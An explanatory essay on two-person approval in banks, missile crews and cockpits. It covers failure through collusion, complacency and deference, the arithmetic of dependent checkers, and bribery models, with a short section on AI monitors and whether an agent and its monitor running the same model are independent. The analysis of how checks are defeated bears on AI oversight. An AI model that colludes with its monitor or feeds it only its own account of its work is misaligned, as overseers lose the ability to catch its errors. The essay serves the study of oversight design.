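# How Two-Person Approval Fails Through Collusion, Complacency and Deference, and Whether AI Monitors Fail the Same Way

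## What two-person approval is and what it assumes

Two-person approval is a safeguard that allows a dangerous or valuable action only if two authorized people agree to it. A company may require two employees to send a large payment. An American missile crew needs two officers to launch, and an airliner carries two pilots, one of whom watches the other fly. The safeguard is meant to keep one person's mistake or dishonesty from causing a disaster.

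Two-person approval is a form of multi-party authorization, which also covers rules that call for three or more approvers. Banks call it dual control or the four-eyes principle. The person who prepares the action is the maker, and the person whose approval it needs is the checker.

Two-person integrity, the military form, covers presence as well as approval. Nobody may be alone with the critical material, even when no one is about to use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the practice, in its glossary entry *two-person control*, as continuous surveillance of the material by at least two authorized people, each able to detect a wrong procedure and familiar with the security requirements. A guard who doesn't know how maintenance should be done would therefore not count as one of the two.

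Separation of duties splits a process into jobs held by different people, so that fraud takes more than one of them. *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020), a chapter of the security engineer Ross Anderson's textbook, treats dual control as one way of separating duties and calls the splitting of jobs functional separation. In its example of corporate purchasing, a line manager decides to buy something, a purchasing clerk raises the order, and a store clerk records the goods' arrival. An accounts clerk then compares the invoice with the order and the store's record and draws up a cheque, which the accounts manager signs. Several of these people hold their own evidence, whereas two managers who sign the same bank guarantee may well be looking at the same document.

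Anderson thinks functional separation is often more important than dual control, because it divides know-how as well as access. But programmers must build it into each application, so the mechanisms may be obscure and poorly tested. Dual control is worth the trouble where a loss would be discovered late. If a bank wrongly guarantees another bank's loan, nobody may notice until the borrower defaults, so the guaranteeing bank wants two managers to approve the guarantee at the start. It can detect losses from a cashier's drawer by counting the money every evening.

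### Three procedures, step by step

Citi's online service for business customers is an ordinary example of maker and checker. Kayhan (2024) explains it to those customers in *Why Dual Approval Matters*. An employee enters a payment, and the system holds it and sends it to a pool of checkers the company has chosen in advance. Kayhan recommends naming at least three checkers, in case one is ill or on holiday. A checker opens the request on a separate device, verifies it and releases the money. The company decides which kinds of payment, and what amounts, need this approval.

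Kayhan gives no figures for how many bad payments the checkers catch. The software can require a second person to click "approve", but it can't ensure that person examines the payment. A checker who reads only what the maker typed can notice an odd amount, but needs the original invoice or a phone call to notice that the account number belongs to someone other than the supplier.

Minuteman missile crews work under a much heavier version of two-person approval. The military newspaper Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that two officers share a control centre 60 feet underground on 24-hour shifts and confirm each step of a long checklist aloud. A launch order arrives as a coded message. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate it before they send any command to a missile. The authorization codes are kept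 in a two-lock safe that takes both officers to open, according to a photo caption in Air Force Global Strike Command's *MAF life*.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the rest of the sequence at Delta One, a control centre that is now part of a historic site. The officers take two launch keys from the safe, and each puts one into his own console. The commander reads out the code letter by letter while the deputy verifies and repeats it. Then both turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both. *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, gives the same sequence for the Minuteman II, an older model. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* reports that crews of today's Minuteman III turn a key and three further switches together.

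Even then the crew has cast only one vote, and a launch needs a second vote from outside the room. If one crew's command arrives alone, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives the other crews a chance to notice and block it. The other crews therefore both vote on launches and act as monitors with a veto.

The U.S. Air Force lets one of the two officers sleep on duty, but both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act at certain times, such as when the authenticators are out of their locked container or when most kinds of visitor are in the room. The officers verify that the order is genuine but do not judge whether it is a good one.

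In an airliner's cockpit, few actions need a second person's approval first. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the two pilots' roles. The pilot flying manages the flight path, even when the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring follows the state of the aircraft, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. For example, if the aircraft is slightly above its approach path, the monitoring pilot calls "one dot high", a reading from the instruments, and the flying pilot answers "correcting" and brings the aircraft back. If the flying pilot ignores two challenges in a row, the airline's procedures may have the monitoring pilot announce "I have control, going around", take over and break off the landing.

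Later guidance (FAA, 2022) describes the same escalation in three stages: alerting the other pilot, suggesting a course of action, and taking the controls. It also warns that after a sudden takeover, both pilots may end up flying, with nobody monitoring.

The second check happens at different times in these procedures. The bank's checker checks the payment before the money moves, and the missile officers act together. The monitoring pilot often steps in after a mistake has already taken the aircraft off its path.

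### Honest errors and dishonest acts

Kayhan recommends dual approval to guard against both mistyped account numbers and theft by employees. The same rule can serve both purposes, but they favor different designs.

To catch an honest error, you want a second person who knows the work well and talks freely with the maker. The maker also wants to get it right, and will explain the work, produce the papers and accept a correction. A colleague at the next desk is close to ideal for this, but may be the worst choice for catching fraud, because that colleague has the same access and the same friends as the maker and is used to believing what the maker says.

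Banks that worry about fraud therefore try to keep the same people from working together for long. In most countries, Anderson writes, they can move staff at random from one task to another, and they force them to take a week or two of holiday each year with no access to the building or the computers. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces a NIST control that similarly advises rotating the people who hold approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion. The drawback is that a checker who has just moved from another department may not recognize a strange transaction.

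Missile launch crews have separate safeguards against deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. The key switches are too far apart for one officer to launch alone. That distance doesn't help if both officers misread a message, so the crew also reads messages aloud and repeats them back.

Giving more people the power to refuse can also block or delay an action that is needed, and designers have to decide how much of that risk to accept. The Air Force wants its missiles to launch only on the president's order, which it calls nuclear surety, and to launch whenever that order comes, which it calls positive control. Each extra person who can refuse makes an unauthorized launch less likely but an ordered launch less certain. Wiese reports that several crews together can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. The Air Force also screens out both people who might launch without orders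 and people who would be less likely to turn the key when ordered. Outside the military, NIST tells organizations, in the same control, to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where safety calls for an immediate response.

### Where the rules came from

The oldest of these rules come from commerce. Anderson describes ancient Middle Eastern warehouses where the keeper sealed tokens for a farmer's goods in a clay envelope and later broke it open in front of a witness. A later method, double-entry bookkeeping, appears in twelfth-century records from Jewish merchants in Cairo, and the first book on it was published in 1494. The method dealt with a problem that arose when firms outgrew the families that owned them and the owners had to rely on hired managers.

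Under double entry, clerks post every transaction to two books. A $100 sale on credit becomes a $100 credit in the sales account and a $100 debit in the account for money that customers owe. At the end of the day the books must cancel out. In all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept the two books, so a clerk who wanted to hide a theft usually needed another's help.

In 1987 the computer scientist Dave Clark and the accountant Dave Wilson turned this practice into a formal model for computer systems. In the Clark-Wilson model, protected data such as an account balance can change only through approved procedures, and each procedure must preserve the data's integrity (for a bank, the books must still balance). The system keeps a list of triples, each allowing one person to run one procedure on one item of data. Whoever writes the list can prevent anyone from carrying out both halves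 of a risky transaction. The system also records every change in a log that users can add to but not alter.

Anderson points out that this model leaves a lot open. The books still balance if a clerk pays money into the wrong customer's account. The model also requires an "appropriate" separation of duties without defining what is appropriate, and he found little systematic discussion of the question in the accounting literature either.

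Nuclear rules put more weight on the second person's competence. The U.S. Air Force's 2020 instruction on nuclear surety requires each member of a two-person team to be trained and certified as reliable, to know the task's safety requirements, and to be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Each member must also act at once to stop it. If a door has two combination locks, no one may know both combinations.

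The Air Force now claims less for its two-person rules than it once did. The 2013 version of *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* said they were designed to make sure that a lone individual "cannot" carry out a wrong act. The 2020 version says they are designed to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is more accurate, because both versions let a team member go briefly out of sight when constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible.

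American military units that hold cryptographic keys, the secret values used to encode and decode messages, follow the same pattern, called two-person integrity. Two authorized people stay present whenever anyone handles the keys, and the safe has two combination locks, with no one knowing both combinations. Someone alone with a key for a few minutes could copy it without leaving a trace, which is a good reason to require a second person whenever someone has access to a key, not only when someone uses it.

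### What has to be true for the second person to help

A second approver adds protection only under certain conditions, and the procedures above secure some of them much better than others.

1. There really are two parties. Two logins do not make two people if one person, or one piece of malicious software, controls both.
2. The parties see separate evidence. A store clerk who counted the boxes has some. A checker who sees only the maker's summary has none.
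3. Each of them does the checking, and neither leaves it to the other.
4. Each is willing and able to refuse. An approver whose manager is standing there waiting for the signature may be neither.
5. They have not agreed to cheat.

Locks and software can help a fair amount with the first condition and somewhat with the second. The other three depend mostly on how people behave. Together, the five conditions affect whether the two checkers are independent, meaning that one's failure does not make the other's more likely. The value of a second check depends largely on this independence.

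Collusion is an agreement between the parties, open or tacit, to defeat the check. A cashier and a supervisor might both sign for a withdrawal they know is false, then share the money. Complacency is approving without really checking, because things are usually fine or because the approver assumes someone else has looked. A manager might release forty payments in a morning without opening one. Deference is giving way, or failing to object, because the other party has more rank, expertise or confidence. A junior accountant might approve the finance director's transfer despite thinking it looks wrong. All three look the same in a bank's records, where each payment has two names against it and nothing appears out of order.

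### Where an AI monitor sits

A monitor is any person, program or AI model that checks an action and can stop it or raise an alarm. An AI monitor receives either a proposed action, such as a payment or a change to a program, or a log of another AI system's actions. It returns a verdict or a score for how suspicious the activity looks. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software blocks the action or sends it to a person.

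An AI system can be either the maker or the checker in a two-party check. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, is the maker when it writes code or drafts a payment for a person to approve. A model that screens an employee's work is the checker. One model may also check another, with a person reviewing only the cases that the checking model flags. The NHI Management Group, which publishes security guidance on "non-human identities" (the accounts through which software acts), calls for strong separation of approvals for high-risk operations by such accounts.

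The same conditions apply, though some are harder to judge. It is unclear whether two accounts that run the same model count as two parties. A monitor that reads only an agent's own description of its work is like the bank checker who reads only the maker's screen. Authority to refuse also depends on the set-up. Some monitors can block an action, while others only add a warning that the last person in the approval chain can dismiss.

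## How much a second check adds when the checkers are not independent

Suppose a clerk gets one payment in a hundred wrong, and a checker overlooks one wrong payment in a hundred. A wrong payment gets through only when both fail, and if they fail independently, the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. In general, if each person fails independently with probability p, both fail with probability p squared. A third independent checker with the same failure rate would lower that to p cubed, or one in a million in this example.

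This arithmetic fails when the two people share a source of error. If the account number on the invoice is smudged, the checker will find it as hard to read as the clerk did. Swain and Guttmann (1980) call the p-squared case "most unusual" in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which they wrote for US nuclear regulators. The handbook's method is still one of the most widely used for estimating how often people will make mistakes.

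### The nuclear industry's dependence formulas

If records show how often a checker fails after the first person has failed, Swain and Guttmann advise using that figure rather than calculating one. But analysts often know how frequently people make a certain mistake and have no data on how frequently others catch it.

For these cases they offer a five-level scale of dependence. Let N be the chance that the second person would fail if the two people's work were independent. The formulas below use N to calculate the chance that the second person fails given that the first has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reprint them from the handbook's final edition of 1983. The figures assume that each person alone fails 1% of the time, so the first makes 10,000 mistakes in a million actions.

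| Dependence | Chance that the second person also fails | With N = 0.01 | Mistakes that pass both, per million actions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 100 | 100-fold |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 | 595 | 17-fold |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | 1,514 | 6.6-fold |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 5,050 | 2-fold |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | None |

The three middle formulas are weighted averages of N and 1. Under low dependence, the second person in effect automatically repeats the first one's failure in one case out of 20 and has the ordinary chance of failing in the other 19.

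Dependence between checkers limits what a better checker can achieve. Suppose training cuts N from 0.01 to 0.001. If the checkers are independent, the reduction grows from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Under low dependence it grows only from 17-fold to just under 20-fold, and under high dependence it stays at about twofold. A bank whose checkers depend on each other would probably gain more by separating them than by training them.

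The analyst has to judge which level of dependence applies. Under Swain and Guttmann's guidelines, dependence is higher when two actions are close in time and place, and when the people are alike in status, training and responsibility. Their example is a person checking their own tax return. They rate adding a column of figures from top to bottom a second time as highly dependent on the first attempt. Adding it from the bottom up has low dependence, though a 3 that looks like an 8 may still mislead the person both times. The same check can also be much more effective against some kinds of mistake than others. Redoing the return a day later, without looking at the first attempt, makes the arithmetic practically independent, but someone who misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it again, so for that mistake the dependence is high or complete.

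Seniority doesn't guarantee a good check either. Swain and Guttmann consider a supervisor who has told an operator to put a valve back in its normal position. Operators forget a single spoken instruction only about once in a thousand times, so supervisors seldom check that the valve was moved. Swain and Guttmann estimate that if the operator does forget, the supervisor will fail to find out nine times in ten. The chance that the valve stays in the wrong position without the supervisor knowing is therefore 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009. They round this up to 0.001, so their final estimate gives no credit for the supervisor's check.

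SPAR-H, a simpler method, replaces much of this judgment with a lookup table. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, include its worksheets in a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst records whether the two actions are by the same crew, close in time and in the same place, and whether the crew received new cues in between. Two actions by the same crew, close in time and in the same place, are rated completely dependent, while a later action by a different crew is rated as having low dependence. Taken literally, the table implies that a colleague at the next desk who approves a payment a minute after the clerk enters it adds nothing. That seems too harsh if the colleague reads the invoice, and Swain and Guttmann think complete dependence between two people is unusual.

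Swain and Guttmann chose the weights in the formulas because they gave believable answers, not on the basis of an experiment. In an earlier application they had used evenly spaced weights of about 25%, 50% and 75%, but they dropped these because the first step, from independence to low dependence, was too big. For two tasks that each had a 1% failure rate, it made a double failure 25 times as likely. A logarithmic scale gave chances of a double failure that they found unrealistically low. They were open about how much of the handbook was judgment, and hoped others would check it.

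Analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park have begun to test them with data from students who ran a simulated reactor start-up. For eight example pairs of actions, they estimate that the weight on repeated failure was between 20% and 100%, always above the handbook's moderate level of about 14%.

These estimates are very rough. Each rests on 12 to 16 trials with one or two double failures, and any pairs of actions in which no student failed both would lower the average. Yang and Park also assume that a student would fail the second action only one time in 1,000 if the first had no influence on it. Yet students failed the first action in 6% to 33% of trials, and assuming a higher failure rate for the second would lower the estimated dependence. The same student also performed both actions in each pair, and one person's errors may well be more closely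 related than those of two different people.

### Why a third or fourth checker adds little

Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who adjusts three sensors in a row, using test equipment set up once for all three. If the set-up is wrong, every sensor will seem to need adjusting, so one mistake can spoil all three adjustments. If each adjustment instead had a separate 1% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only one time in a million.

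They assume that the technician will adjust the first sensor without suspecting anything. When the second also seems to be off, they estimate a 90% chance that the technician becomes suspicious and finds the real fault. A technician who isn't suspicious by then will adjust the third sensor too. With a 1% chance of a wrong set-up, the chance of getting all three wrong is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The shared cause makes the triple failure a thousand times as likely as it would be if the three errors were independent.

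Reliability engineers often describe common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, which they use for duplicated machinery such as pumps. Beta (β) is the share of one component's failures that come from a cause that disables all the others too. The remaining failures are independent. If n checkers each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

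The second term shrinks quickly as n grows. The first term doesn't contain n, so no number of extra checkers reduces it.

The next table compares three ways of adding people, again with p = 0.01. For a series of checkers, the SPAR-H worksheets assign at least moderate dependence to the third error in a row and at least high dependence to the fourth. The SPAR-H column counts the maker's mistake as the first error, starts with low dependence and then applies those minimums. The last column uses a beta of 5%, chosen for illustration.

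| People, including the maker | Mistakes per million if independent | With the SPAR-H minimums | With a beta of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 595 | 590 |
| 3 | 1 | 90 | 501 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 46 | 500 |

For two people, a beta of 5% gives almost the same result as low dependence. The two columns differ from the third person on. Under the SPAR-H minimums, a third person cuts the remaining mistakes more than sixfold, and a fourth halves them again. With the beta factor, a third person removes only 15% of the remaining mistakes, and a fourth removes almost none.

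Which column is closer to the truth depends on the shared cause. A forged invoice good enough to fool anyone fits the beta-factor model, because the tenth checker will accept it as readily as the second. The model fits less well when two colleagues happen to share a bad habit, because a third may not have it. Settling the question requires counting joint failures, as researchers have done for double-checking in hospitals and for AI models that make the same mistakes.

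### What extra approvals block

An approver can also refuse a good action. Suppose that each approver accepts 10% of bad actions and refuses 5% of good ones, and that these errors are independent. An organization can choose how many people to ask and how many of them must approve.

| Rule | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 5% |
| One of two must approve | 19% | 0.25% |
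| Two of two must approve | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.73% |

Suppose each approver accepts 10% of bad actions and 95% of good ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, only 1% of bad actions pass (0.1 × 0.1), but almost 10% of good ones are blocked (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If one approval is enough, only 0.25% of good actions are blocked (0.05 × 0.05), but 19% of bad ones pass (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

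Under the two-of-three rule, a bad action passes if at least two approvers are wrong. The chance is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 for exactly two, plus 0.1³ for all three, which comes to 2.8%. This rule passes fewer bad actions and blocks fewer good ones than a single approver does, though it takes up more people's time.

Whether two-of-two is worth its extra strictness depends on how rare bad actions are and how much harm they do. Take 100,000 payments, of which 100 are bad. On average, two-of-two lets through one bad payment and blocks about 9,740 good ones, while two-of-three lets through 2.8 bad payments and blocks about 724 good ones. The stricter rule therefore blocks roughly 5,000 extra good payments for each extra bad one it stops. That may be worthwhile if a bad payment could ruin the company and a blocked one takes only a phone call to resolve, but it seems excessive for most office payments.

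Two-of-two approval has less advantage over two-of-three when approvers' wrongful acceptances share causes. If 20% of each approver's wrongful acceptances came from causes that fool everyone, two-of-two would pass 2.6% of bad actions and two-of-three would pass 3.8%. Two-of-two would then stop only 1.2 more bad actions in every hundred, down from 1.8 when wrongful acceptances are independent. If wrongful refusals stayed independent, two-of-two would still block almost one good action in ten.

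### Whether more guards can mean less security

All of this arithmetic depends on the assumption that adding a person leaves everyone else as careful as before. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts had urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites, but Sagan warned that doing so could make the sites less secure.

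One danger is common-cause failure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* recounts Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, an added guard could be an insider who works for the attackers. If each guard has a 0.1% chance of being an insider, a force of 10 has a 1% chance of containing at least one, and a force of 50 has almost a 5% chance.

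Sagan's second worry is social shirking, when people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. He gives military examples and thinks it can happen even in elite units. His third is overcompensation. Managers who feel safer take on more risk, for instance by running more dangerous facilities, and use up the protection they gained.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, agreed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that guards affect one another's performance, and he added to the list. Plants that expand quickly may overwork their guards, skimp on background checks and training, or hold down pay. Interviews with guards and other sources gave some evidence that all of this had happened at some American plants after 2001.

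But Bunn argued that adding guards can also improve security, so the overall benefit need not be small. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight. It would also have enough people to apply a two-person rule to its own critical tasks. Against three attackers, one traitor could be disastrous in a force of five guards but would probably make little difference in a force of 20.

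Sagan and Bunn also disagree about how steep the decline is. In Sagan's shirking example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If any one guard can stop the attack, and their chances are otherwise independent, the force's effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead has each added guard cut everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. If the cut is only 5%, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards.

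Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them apparently don't expect a collapse. This is weak evidence, since Sagan argues that such people overestimate the value of extra guards. Still, a model in which six guards provide no security is hard to believe. Bunn's better point is that there were no public data on how strong any of these effects are. He proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage, although guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual.

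Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument. The model starts with eight guards for a job that takes ten, and managers hire more for as long as they feel insecure. Hiring closes the gap when none of Sagan's effects are switched on. When the insider effect is switched on, security rises at first but falls before reaching the target. The managers respond by hiring even more guards, which makes infiltration easier.

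That result depends heavily on the numbers Ghaffarzadegan chose. In the equations of a conference version, the infiltration rate jumps 20-fold once the force is 20% larger than its managers can supervise. At that point, the 12 guards include an average of 0.12 infiltrators, enough to more than double the attackers' strength. Security recovers when the managers' capacity to supervise grows along with the force.

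In the shirking part of the simulation, each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when the force is 20% larger than the job needs, and to 55% when it is twice as large. If the job needs ten guards, twelve do the work of 8.4, and it takes 17 or 18 to do the work of ten. Because the managers keep hiring until they have that many, Ghaffarzadegan treats shirking as a source of waste that makes the insider problem worse, not as a backfire in itself. But an organization that stopped hiring at 12 would be less secure than it was with ten.

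Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself either, though it left the simulated sites more exposed to infiltration. In the published version, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) concludes that the results support two of Sagan's three hypotheses, common-cause failure and shirking. The support is weaker than this suggests, because only the insider effect was enough by itself to make the system backfire, and the simulation assumed Sagan's effects from the start. The simulation can show what would happen if those effects were strong, but we would need observations of real guards to know whether they are.

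Sagan's argument applies only partly to two-person approval. An armed guard can do harm alone, but a dishonest approver still needs a second signature. The insider problem grows when any two people in a pool can approve and the company enlarges that pool. Three people form three possible pairs, and ten form 45.

Shirking carries over directly, and it does more damage when the checkers' mistakes are already linked. Suppose someone working alone makes mistakes 1% of the time, and sharing the job makes both people more careless. If their mistakes are independent, each person's error rate would have to rise tenfold before the pair did as badly as one person alone. Under low dependence it would have to rise eightfold, and under high dependence it would only have to double.

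## Collusion: when the approvers agree to break the rule

A dishonest clerk who faces a two-person rule can look for a checker willing to sign. The clerk's offer has to be worth more to the checker than refusing honestly, and more than whatever the bank pays for reporting an attempted fraud. Economists have a fairly simple way to work out when such an offer can succeed.

### When a corrupt deal pays

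The standard model of collusion comes from the French economist Jean Tirole. His working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), published in a journal the next year, describes three parties: a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. In a bank, the shareholders are the principal, the maker is the agent and the checker is the supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would cost the agent money, and can hide it but can't forge it. The agent may therefore pay the supervisor to hide it. Tirole concludes that the principal must pay the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the agent would pay to keep it hidden.

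A simplified case shows the sums involved. Let G be the gain from a fraud, q the chance that someone else discovers it later, L the penalty for each party if that happens, and R the reward for a checker who reports the maker's offer. Assume that the bank gets its money back if it discovers the fraud. Before paying any bribe, the maker can expect (1 − q)G − qL. The checker wants a bribe that covers an expected penalty of qL and the lost reward R. Both can come out ahead if:

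(1 − q)G − 2qL > R

With a gain of 1,000,000, a penalty of 500,000 and q at 0.2, the maker expects 800,000 − 100,000, or 700,000, and would pay any bribe below that. Without a reward to lose, the checker would accept any bribe above 100,000. To prevent the deal, the bank has to offer a reward of at least 600,000, which raises the checker's price to 700,000. If q is 0.5, the maker expects only 250,000 and the checker already wants 250,000, so almost any reward is enough. Each extra percentage point in the chance of detection cuts the necessary reward by 20,000.

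A reward that deters fraud costs the bank little, because nobody has anything to report. But unlike better detection, a reward of 600,000 gives employees a reason to stage fraud, because it is larger than the maker's penalty. Two employees could stage an attempt, have one report the other, and share a profit of 100,000 after the penalty.

The assumption that the bank gets its money back is generous. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about frauds that people commit against their own employers. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), 56% of the victims had recovered nothing, and only 15% had recovered everything. If the thieves keep the money even when they are caught, the left side of the formula becomes G − 2qL. The bank then needs a reward of 800,000 at q = 0.2, and still needs 500,000 at q = 0.5. The size of the reward therefore depends heavily on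 whether the bank discovers the fraud before the money is gone.

The penalty may also be smaller than it looks. Employers in the ACFE survey referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction, so roughly two in five discovered frauds ended in a conviction.

A third approver makes the deal harder, even one who would miss the same mistakes as everyone else, because the maker now has to bribe two people and three people risk a penalty. At q = 0.2, the three have 500,000 to share, and a reward of 250,000 for each checker would use up all of it.

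The maker can also pay the checker not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of bribe to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it if monitoring takes little effort and is likely to turn something up. This makes sense, because a checker who can earn a reward with a two-minute phone call gives up a lot by agreeing not to make it. If the check takes a whole afternoon and usually finds nothing, a small bribe is enough to persuade the checker to skip it.

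### Finding a willing partner

The formula assumes that the maker knows whom to ask, but in practice asking is dangerous. Suppose that honest checkers report every offer, which costs the maker the full 500,000, and that dishonest ones agree to split evenly the 600,000 that the deal is worth at q = 0.2. Even without any reward, an offer to a randomly chosen checker then loses money on average if more than 37.5% of checkers are honest.

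This is the best argument for random pairing. It stops a maker from choosing a friend as the checker, so a maker who wants to collude has to risk asking a stranger. *Banking and Bookkeeping* gives the example of bank call centres, which assign customers to staff at random so that an employee can't easily arrange to serve an accomplice.

If a payment system picks a random checker each time a payment is submitted, a maker can cancel and resubmit until it picks a friend. With one friend among 20 checkers, the chance of getting that friend is 5% on one draw but 64% over 20 draws. The system should therefore keep the same checker for a resubmitted payment, and someone should review makers who cancel often. A pool in which any checker may open any request gives even less protection, because the friend can open the request first.

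Checkers from another unit are harder to recruit into collusion for similar reasons. Anderson thinks controls split across business units may work better than controls among close colleagues, because people who sit together find it hard to maintain limited trust in each other. He bases this on his experience in banks and gives no measurements of the effect.

The bribe model leaves out much of how people come to collude. A checker might approve the first irregular payment as a favor to a colleague who is in a hurry. By the third or fourth, the checker can't report the colleague without confessing too. A reward of 600,000 for reporting is worth only 100,000 to someone who would also face a penalty of 500,000. An amnesty for the first person to come forward would restore most of the incentive to report.

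The model also assumes that both sides honor the bribe agreement, though neither can enforce it in court. People who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to keep their word, and moving one of them to another job removes that reason.

Threats, like bribes, can make an approver break the rule. Anderson reports that the better-run banks tell staff that these controls protect them from blackmail and kidnapping, since there is less point in threatening someone who can't release the money alone.

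### Punjab National Bank

One of India's largest bank frauds used bank guarantees, which Anderson thinks call for dual control. On 14 February 2018, the state-owned Punjab National Bank told the stock exchanges that it had found a fraud of $1.77 billion at a branch in Mumbai (Narayan, 2018, *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India*). Nirav Modi, a billionaire jeweller, was at the centre of the fraud.

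The guarantees were letters of undertaking, in which Punjab National Bank promised to cover loans its customers took from other banks' overseas branches. Punjab National Bank should have issued them only within an approved credit limit or against a full cash deposit.

*Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai, 2025) summarizes the case brought by India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI). Gokulnath Shetty was a deputy manager in the branch's foreign exchange department, and Manoj Kharat held the more junior post of single-window operator there. Prosecutors accuse them of sending guarantees for Modi's firms over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions, without their superiors' approval and without entering the guarantees in the bank's own system. The first complaint covered eight guarantees from one week in February 2017, worth about $44 million.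 The CBI eventually counted 1,214 guarantees between 2011 and 2017, with a total face value of about $3.73 billion.

These are allegations. Shetty's lawyer said his client was not guilty, and Modi denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *RBI and other agencies missed warning signs* (2018).

The bank's SWIFT terminals were not connected to its main accounting software. Balancing the books would never have revealed a guarantee that nobody had entered in them. To find it, someone had to compare the SWIFT messages the branch sent with the bank's internal records, or check the bank's accounts at foreign banks, where the borrowed money arrived.

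India's central bank had asked for this kind of comparison on 3 August 2016, when it wrote to bank executives about SWIFT security and told them to reconcile their accounts abroad. A week later it warned them about a similar fraud at another state-owned bank. Prosecutors accused senior managers at Punjab National Bank of failing to act, but in September 2025 the court discharged one of them, the former executive director K.V. Brahmaji Rao. The prosecutor had accepted that Rao took no part in issuing the guarantees.

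The internal auditors were supposed to check SWIFT transactions every day. Indian authorities arrested two who had sat with Shetty in the branch, but the arrests don't establish whether they colluded with him or were merely careless. A former central bank official told Reuters that such auditors sometimes sign whatever is put in front of them. The second approver's role is also unclear. Firstpost's *Why Rs 11400 cr Punjab National Bank fraud went on unnoticed* cites court documents that describe Shetty logging in to SWIFT with passwords, so one person may at times have controlled both approvals.

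Rotation or compulsory leave might have ended this much sooner. Shetty was able to issue the guarantees for about seven years, and the fraud came to light only after he retired in 2017. But leave alone would not have been enough. Colleagues told Reuters that he declined to show others how to use SWIFT and that nobody worked on it while he was away. Customers preferred to wait for him. Compulsory leave exposes a fraud only if someone else does the absent person's job for long enough that the scheme needs attention during that time.

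The bank did rotate its external auditors, using 18 firms in seven years, and none could examine its operations for long. One auditor who inspected the branch in 2011 and 2012 asked why Modi was getting so much credit. He recalled executives answering, "Let this go this time." The bank kept replacing auditors who might have understood the problem, while Shetty stayed in the same job.

Money may not explain Shetty's part in it. He admitted issuing the first letters in 2010 and many more later, but denied that he gained financially, according to the International Chamber of Commerce. He would have had reason to deny taking bribes even if he had taken them. Still, the jeweller's representatives spent hours in his office and sometimes ate lunch there, and years of such contact can make it awkward for an official to refuse a request even if he is never paid.

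### Cheating among missile officers

About 200 officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana staffed the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles. They took three written tests a month, each of about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders sometimes based promotions on the scores alone, and the officers felt they needed 100%.

In early 2014 the Air Force investigated a ring of four officers who had been sending others test answers by phone. It found signs of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013, according to a Defense Department press briefing (2014). Investigators reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 28 officers both sent and received answers, 30 received test information, 16 others sent answers or asked for them, and five knew about the cheating but did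 not report it.

The two-person rule at the launch console depends on each officer being able to recognize a wrong act by the other, and the tests were part of the Air Force's evidence that they could. The cheating weakened that evidence, though it didn't break the rule itself. It probably did little damage to the officers' competence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 missile officers from across the force retook the test and 95.6% passed, in line with past results. If many officers had passed earlier tests only because they had the answers, the rate should have dropped.

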